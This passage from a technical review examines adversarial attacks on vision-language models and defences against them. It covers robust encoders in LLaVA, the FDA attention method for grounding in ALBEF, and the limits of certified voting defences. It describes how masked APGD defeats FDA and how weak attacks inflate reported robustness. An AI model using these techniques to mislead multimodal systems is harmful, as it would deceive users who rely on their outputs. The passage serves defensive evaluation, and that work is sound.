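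$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x_i),\,W\phi_r(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $B$ is the number of images in a batch. After the conversion, one can compare the vectors with CLIP's text vectors and classify images by category name. The researchers did this under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. If a simple linear conversion preserves both accuracy and robustness, the encoder already organises images much as CLIP does, so a language model should be able to use its features.

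Two large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well on this test. They learned first from web-scale image-text pairs, as CLIP did, and then from ImageNet's labels, with perturbed images in both stages. Encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did much worse.

Malik and colleagues then attacked the complete LLaVA models with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In the strongest setting, the attack uses several reference captions or answers for each image and retries the images on which it has not yet succeeded. The table shows results for this setting at 8/255. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles human-written captions and can exceed 100. Question scores are accuracies.

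| Encoder | Captions: clean | Captions: attacked | Questions: clean | Questions: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

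The AdvXLCLIP encoders went through only the web-scale training stage, not the ImageNet stage. Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scored 28.5 points higher than FARE on captions and 11.7 percentage points higher on questions. Size does not explain its advantage, because it is the same size as the CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders in the table.

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial pretraining on images and text matters most, and that scale alone is not enough. Their results show that this pretraining works well, but they do not separate the effect of text from that of scale. The ImageNet-only encoder was smaller and learned from far fewer images, and no encoder had large-scale adversarial pretraining without text. AdvXLCLIP's lead over AdvXL does not separate the two effects either, because both had the web-scale stage. The lead suggests that the ImageNet stage did harm. For the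 H-sized encoders, the score for attacked MS COCO captions was 57.2 without that stage and 43.9 with it.

The evidence for the predictive test is also limited. The test compared six robust encoders, but only three of them were built into LLaVA, two that had done well and one that had done poorly. The AdvXLCLIP encoders, which proved best, were not among the six.

The last row of the table shows the effect of adversarially training LLaVA itself. The attacker's perturbations targeted the whole model, but training updated only the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder. This helped when the encoder was already robust. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, it lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under attack near zero. The later layers evidently could not learn to recover the right caption from badly damaged features. Training the robust encoder along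 with the other layers reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

The features show the same weakness. The cosine similarity between an image's features before and after the attack was 0.53 with the ordinary CLIP encoder and about 0.95 with the robust encoder and adversarial tuning. Adding random noise to the attacked image raised CLIP's figure to 0.71 and restored much of LLaVA's performance, even when the attacker averaged gradients over many noisy copies. But Malik and colleagues warn that this protection does not extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers.

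### The cost on clean images

A robust encoder has to give nearly the same vector to an image and to every perturbed version of it within the attack budget. If two images differ only by a faint detail within that budget, the encoder has to ignore the detail, even when the detail would help on clean images. This is one reason adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

Robust encoders can lose more accuracy on fine detail than on general content. In Malik and colleagues' tests, FARE lowered accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general questions about images, from 75.5% to 67.1%, a relative loss of 11%. On TextVQA, whose questions require reading words in the picture, accuracy fell from 42.9% to 31.0%, a relative loss of 28%. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the relative losses were 4% on VQAv2 and 9% on TextVQA. Screen-clicking models have to read the labels on small buttons, so a robust encoder might reduce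 their accuracy more than caption scores suggest.

The ImageNet stage especially hurt the ability to read text in images. On clean TextVQA images, AdvXLCLIP-H scored 42.3%, almost the same as CLIP, while AdvXL-H scored 21.0%. AdvXLCLIP-H averaged 100.0 when captioning clean images and 44.2 on attacked ones, so it gained robustness with almost no loss in captioning. But its encoder is larger than CLIP's, and AdvXLCLIP-L, whose encoder is the same size as CLIP's, lost four points.

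Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $p$ of images carries the strongest attack, CLIP's average accuracy is $54.6(1-p)$, because the model answers none of the attacked questions correctly. FARE's average is $48.5-34.4p$, which is higher only if attackers alter more than about 30% of the images. For AdvXLCLIP-L, the break-even share is about 9%. These averages treat all errors alike, so a user who fears one disastrous click may accept a much larger loss of clean accuracy.

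### Would a robust encoder protect grounding?

None of Malik and colleagues' tests requires a model to produce a bounding box. The closest is POPE, in which the model says whether a named object is in the picture. Its answers are scored by F1, which penalises both missed and invented objects. On clean images, CLIP scored 86.4, FARE 77.1 and AdvXLCLIP-L 83.4, or 84.8 with adversarial tuning. A model can do well on POPE without being able to tell which of two cups a phrase refers to.

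Grounding may require more stable features than recognition does. Suppose an attack can move any region's vector by at most $\rho$. If text vectors have length one, each score changes by at most $\rho$, so the gap between two scores can close by at most $2\rho$. In the invented scores for the desk photograph, the red cup scores 0.03 higher than the blue cup for "the cup left of the laptop", so this choice is guaranteed only if $\rho$ is below 0.015. The red cup's score for "a cup" is 0.12 higher than its score for "a laptop", so its category is safe up to 0.06. An encoder could therefore be stable enough to recognise both cups but not to choose the right one. In addition, FARE's loss applies to the vector of the whole image, so it does not directly constrain the vectors of individual regions.

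Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. Their own defence is FDA, but they also trained ALBEF with TeCoA and FARE for comparison and tested it on RefCOCO+. The table shows accuracy before and after an untargeted PGD attack at 2/255.

| Training | testA: clean | testA: attacked | testB: clean | testB: attacked |
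|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9% | 48.5% | 46.3% | 33.1% |
| TeCoA | 64.7% | 56.5% | 45.0% | 42.0% |
| FARE | 64.2% | 54.8% | 44.7% | 41.8% |

Adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 roughly halved the accuracy lost on testA and reduced the loss on testB by even more. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.2 to 1.7 points. By the same calculation as before, TeCoA's average accuracy on testA is higher if attackers alter more than about 13% of the images.

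TeCoA did slightly better than FARE, so its shared label for all cups did no visible harm here, though one epoch of training may have been too short for such harm to appear. Tian and colleagues also did not try the stronger feature guidance attack on the defended models. With the same budget, that attack lowered an undefended ALBEF to 42.2% on testA, well below the 48.5% in the table.

### Subtracting the attention of function words

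Tian and colleagues propose that words such as "the" and "of" make fused models easier to attack. These words accompany almost every kind of picture, so they carry little information about any one of them. An attacker who wants an image to match a false text may therefore find it easier to strengthen the image's links with these words than with a specific word such as "laptop". FDA is meant to remove the influence of these common words from the cross-attention.

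In ordinary cross-attention, queries $Q$ come from the words and keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the image patches. One attention head, which is one of several parallel copies of this computation, produces

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. FDA runs a parallel calculation for the function words. For "the cup left of the laptop", it hides "cup", "left" and "laptop" from the text encoder and keeps "the", "of" and "the", along with the token that summarises the sentence. The resulting queries $Q_f$ give the scores

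$$S_f = \frac{Q_f K^\top}{\sqrt d}$$

FDA then normalises these scores in two ways. Normalising across the patches shows where in the image each function word attends. Normalising across the words shows which function word responds most strongly to each patch. Multiplying both results by $V$ gives two estimates of the distraction, $A_t$ and $A_v$. FDA subtracts each from the full attention and keeps the smaller result, entry by entry:

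$$\hat A = \min\big(A-G(A_t),\ A-G(A_v)\big)$$

where $G$ is a gate that controls how much to subtract. If an entry of $A$ is 0.60 and the gated distractions are 0.10 and 0.25, the two results are 0.50 and 0.35, and FDA keeps 0.35.

As the equations are written, FDA subtracts mixtures of patch features, not attention weights. These mixtures can have negative entries, so the smaller of two results does not always mean less attention to the distracting patch. Tian and colleagues fine-tune the model with FDA in place for ten epochs so that it learns to use the altered values. The robustness is "free" in the sense that they add no trainable weights and use no perturbed images. For grounding, they apply FDA to half the attention heads in ALBEF's first two fusion layers. ALBEF's heatmap normally comes from the third layer, so FDA changes that layer's input but not how it computes attention.

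Tests on retrieval with ALBEF partly support the explanation. Deleting function words from the text reduced the success of PGD and APGD by only 1.6% on average, while FDA, which subtracts the attention of those words instead, reduced it by 23.1%. The words themselves are evidently useful. But subtracting the attention of adjectives reduced attack success by 15.1%, about two thirds of FDA's reduction. Adjectives such as "red" carry a lot of meaning, so the benefit cannot come entirely from suppressing words that carry little.

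The choice of heads also matters more than the explanation suggests. With FDA in all the fusion layers, using the first six of each layer's twelve heads reduced attack success by 6.5%, while using the last six increased it by 8.7%. Attention heads have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect the first six to be better. Tian and colleagues nonetheless describe the method as insensitive to these settings. They also used the first six heads on TCL and on BLIP, a related model with more pretraining data.

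### Words that grounding may need

FDA's list of function words includes "above", "below", "under", "between", "no" and "not". In many referring expressions, these words determine which region is correct. For example, only the preposition distinguishes "the cup under the shelf" from "the cup above the shelf".

With FDA, clean accuracy on RefCOCO+ rose from 65.9% to 66.8% on testA but fell slightly on the validation split, from 58.5% to 58.1%, and on testB, from 46.3% to 46.1%. These tests were unlikely to reveal a problem with spatial words, because RefCOCO+ phrases avoid location words. Running the same model on RefCOCO would show whether it still handles them. The 2026 Ref-Adv benchmark, which has many negated phrases, would be a good test of whether the model still handles "not".

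### What the 90% reduction means

Tian and colleagues report that FDA reduces attack success on grounding by about 90%. Their targeted attack tries to make ALBEF choose the box of another object, or the top left corner if the image has only one object. An attack succeeds if the chosen box has an IoU above 0.5 with the target. The table gives the results for APGD on testA at 2/255.

| Measure | Undefended | With FDA |
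|---|---|---|
| Box on the target before the attack | 10.40% | 11.47% |
| Box on the target after the attack | 20.40% | 13.60% |
| Attack success rate as reported | 11.16% | 2.41% |

ALBEF chose the attacker's box for about a tenth of the phrases even without an attack. The reported rate leaves these cases out. If $b$ and $a$ are the percentages before and after the attack, the figures in the last row equal

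$$100\times\frac{a-b}{100-b}$$

Subtracting the earlier errors is sensible because the attack did not cause them, but it also makes the starting rate low. Without the defence, the attack failed on almost 90% of the phrases it could have affected, so the defence had little to prevent. With those errors subtracted, FDA removed 78% of the attack's effect, while the total share of boxes on the target fell by a third.

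On testB, the defended model chose the attacker's box slightly less often after the attack than before it, and the paper's main table records these results as 0.00%. Averaged over both splits and three attacks, the defence reduced attack success at 2/255 from 8.3% to 0.9%. Tian and colleagues report an average relative reduction of 93.16%, which counts the slightly negative results on testB as reductions of more than 100%. Counting them as zero gives 90.4%, so the claim of about 90% holds either way, but the absolute reduction is only about seven percentage points.

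TeCoA and FARE did much worse in this comparison, with rates of 7.72% and 10.42% on testA under APGD. Tian and colleagues trained both at 1/255 to keep their clean accuracy close to FDA's, and for grounding they trained them for only one epoch. This is a fair test of how much robustness each method can gain for a small loss of clean accuracy, but it does not show that FDA is more robust than adversarial training in general, because the attacks used two and four times the training budget. By comparison, Malik and colleagues trained their FARE encoder at 4/255.

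The targeted attack also appears to have been weak. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so a well-optimised attack should not become less successful with the larger budget. On the undefended model, however, PGD's success on testB fell from 6.07% to 4.39%, and APGD's success on testA stayed at 11.16%. Tian and colleagues say they followed Gao and colleagues' settings, but the attacks in that work raised the probability of written coordinates, which ALBEF does not produce. Tian and colleagues do not specify which loss they used to move ALBEF's heatmap.

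They also do not report an untargeted attack on grounding against FDA alone. They tested FDA against such attacks only in combination with TeCoA and FARE, where adding it changed accuracy under attack by between −0.8 and +1.4 points. Nearly all the robustness to untargeted attacks came from adversarial training.

### Hiding the function words from the attack

Tian and colleagues gave the attacker full access to FDA and included one attack designed specifically against it. Masked APGD hides the function words in the text while it computes the perturbation, forcing the optimisation to rely on the other words. It did no better than plain APGD on grounding but made a large difference on retrieval. The table shows success rates at 2/255 for attempts to make an altered image appear among the top results for a false caption.

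| Model | APGD: undefended | APGD: FDA | Masked APGD: undefended | Masked APGD: FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 14.68% | 12.44% | 65.88% | 58.66% |
| TCL | 70.55% | 48.38% | 66.66% | 68.48% |
| BLIP | 63.26% | 18.96% | 50.19% | 40.98% |

On TCL, FDA appeared to stop about a third of the attacks until the attacker masked the function words. Masked APGD then succeeded more often against FDA than against the undefended model, and the gap widened at 4/255, where it succeeded 86.24% of the time against FDA and 81.63% against the undefended model. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better on each model. On that basis, FDA lowered the success rate substantially only on BLIP, from 63.26% to 40.98%. The rate fell from 65.88% to 58.66% on ALBEF and from 70.55% to 68.48% on TCL.

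In the ALBEF row, masking the function words made the attack more than four times as successful on an undefended model, so plain APGD was far from the strongest possible attack. The low success rates on grounding might likewise reflect a weak attack more than a robust model.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a gradient-free attack, which would help to rule out gradient masking. FDA's minimum passes a gradient through only one of its two branches for each entry, which could make optimisation harder. An attacker could replace the minimum with an average while computing the perturbation, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax. A simpler check would be to test the defended model on perturbations computed on an undefended ALBEF. If these fooled it more often than perturbations computed on the defended model itself, the direct attack would have been missing successful perturbations.

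### Damage before or during the match

TeCoA and FARE rest on the assumption that a perturbation does its harm in the image encoder, before the text plays any role. If the encoder's output hardly changes, the rest of the model receives almost the same information as it would from the clean image. The LLaVA experiments support this assumption for captioning and question answering, since retraining the later layers could not make up for a fragile encoder.

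FDA assumes that the attacked image features still contain enough information to find the object, and that the model loses this information when it combines the features with words. If so, FDA defends the association step itself. Nobody has tested this assumption directly, but one could do so with Malik and colleagues' measurement of feature similarity, by comparing ALBEF's image features before and after an attack, with and without FDA. If FDA protects the association step, the features should move about as far as they do in the undefended model, while the box stays on the right object. If the features move less, the fine-tuning has made the encoder more stable, and the explanation based on function words would lose much of its support.

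The results are consistent with the two defences protecting against different failures. Adversarial training helped against untargeted attacks, which can succeed by damaging the features in general, and FDA did better against attempts to redirect the box. But the targeted attack was too weak to establish this. An attack on ALBEF's heatmap designed to swap the two cups would be a stronger test.

The approaches also differ in which systems they can protect. Almost every grounding system has a vision encoder, so robust encoders could be used widely, although fitting them into a detector or screen-clicking model may require retraining. FDA needs cross-attention between words and image patches, which CLIP lacks. Tian and colleagues have not applied it to LLaVA or the Qwen models, which process image and text tokens together in the language model.

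### Guarantees for changes to both image and text

Neither defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail. *MMCert* (2024) offers such a guarantee for models with more than one input, even if an attacker changes several inputs at once. The method randomly keeps a small part of each input, runs the model on many such combinations and takes a vote. It was tested on finding the road in driving scenes and recognising emotions from video and sound. No published work appears to have extended it to grounding.

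The guarantee depends on how many of the reduced inputs escape the attack. Suppose an image has $n_1$ pixels, of which the attacker changes $r_1$ and the defence keeps $k_1$, and the phrase has $n_2$, $r_2$ and $k_2$ words in the same roles. The share of combinations that contain nothing altered is

$$q = \frac{\binom{n_1-r_1}{k_1}}{\binom{n_1}{k_1}}\cdot\frac{\binom{n_2-r_2}{k_2}}{\binom{n_2}{k_2}}$$

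The attack can influence only the remaining $1-q$ of the votes. At worst, all of these votes switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner still wins if its original lead exceeds $2(1-q)$.

Short phrases make this condition hard to meet. "The cup left of the laptop" has six words. If the attacker changes one and the defence keeps two, both kept words are unchanged in two thirds of the combinations. The right box would need a lead of more than two thirds of the votes, even with an unaltered image. But many votes would be based on pairs such as "the cup" or "of the", which cannot distinguish the red cup from the blue one.

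The method also doesn't suit ordinary PGD attacks, which change nearly every pixel by a small amount, so $q$ is close to zero and the guarantee disappears. It suits patch attacks better, because a patch leaves most of the image unchanged. But if a patch covers 2% of the pixels, more than half of the combinations avoid it only when each keeps at most 34 pixels, which is far too few to find a cup. Keeping larger blocks of the image would preserve more of each object, but a patch can overlap several blocks, and the votes would still have to agree on a box.
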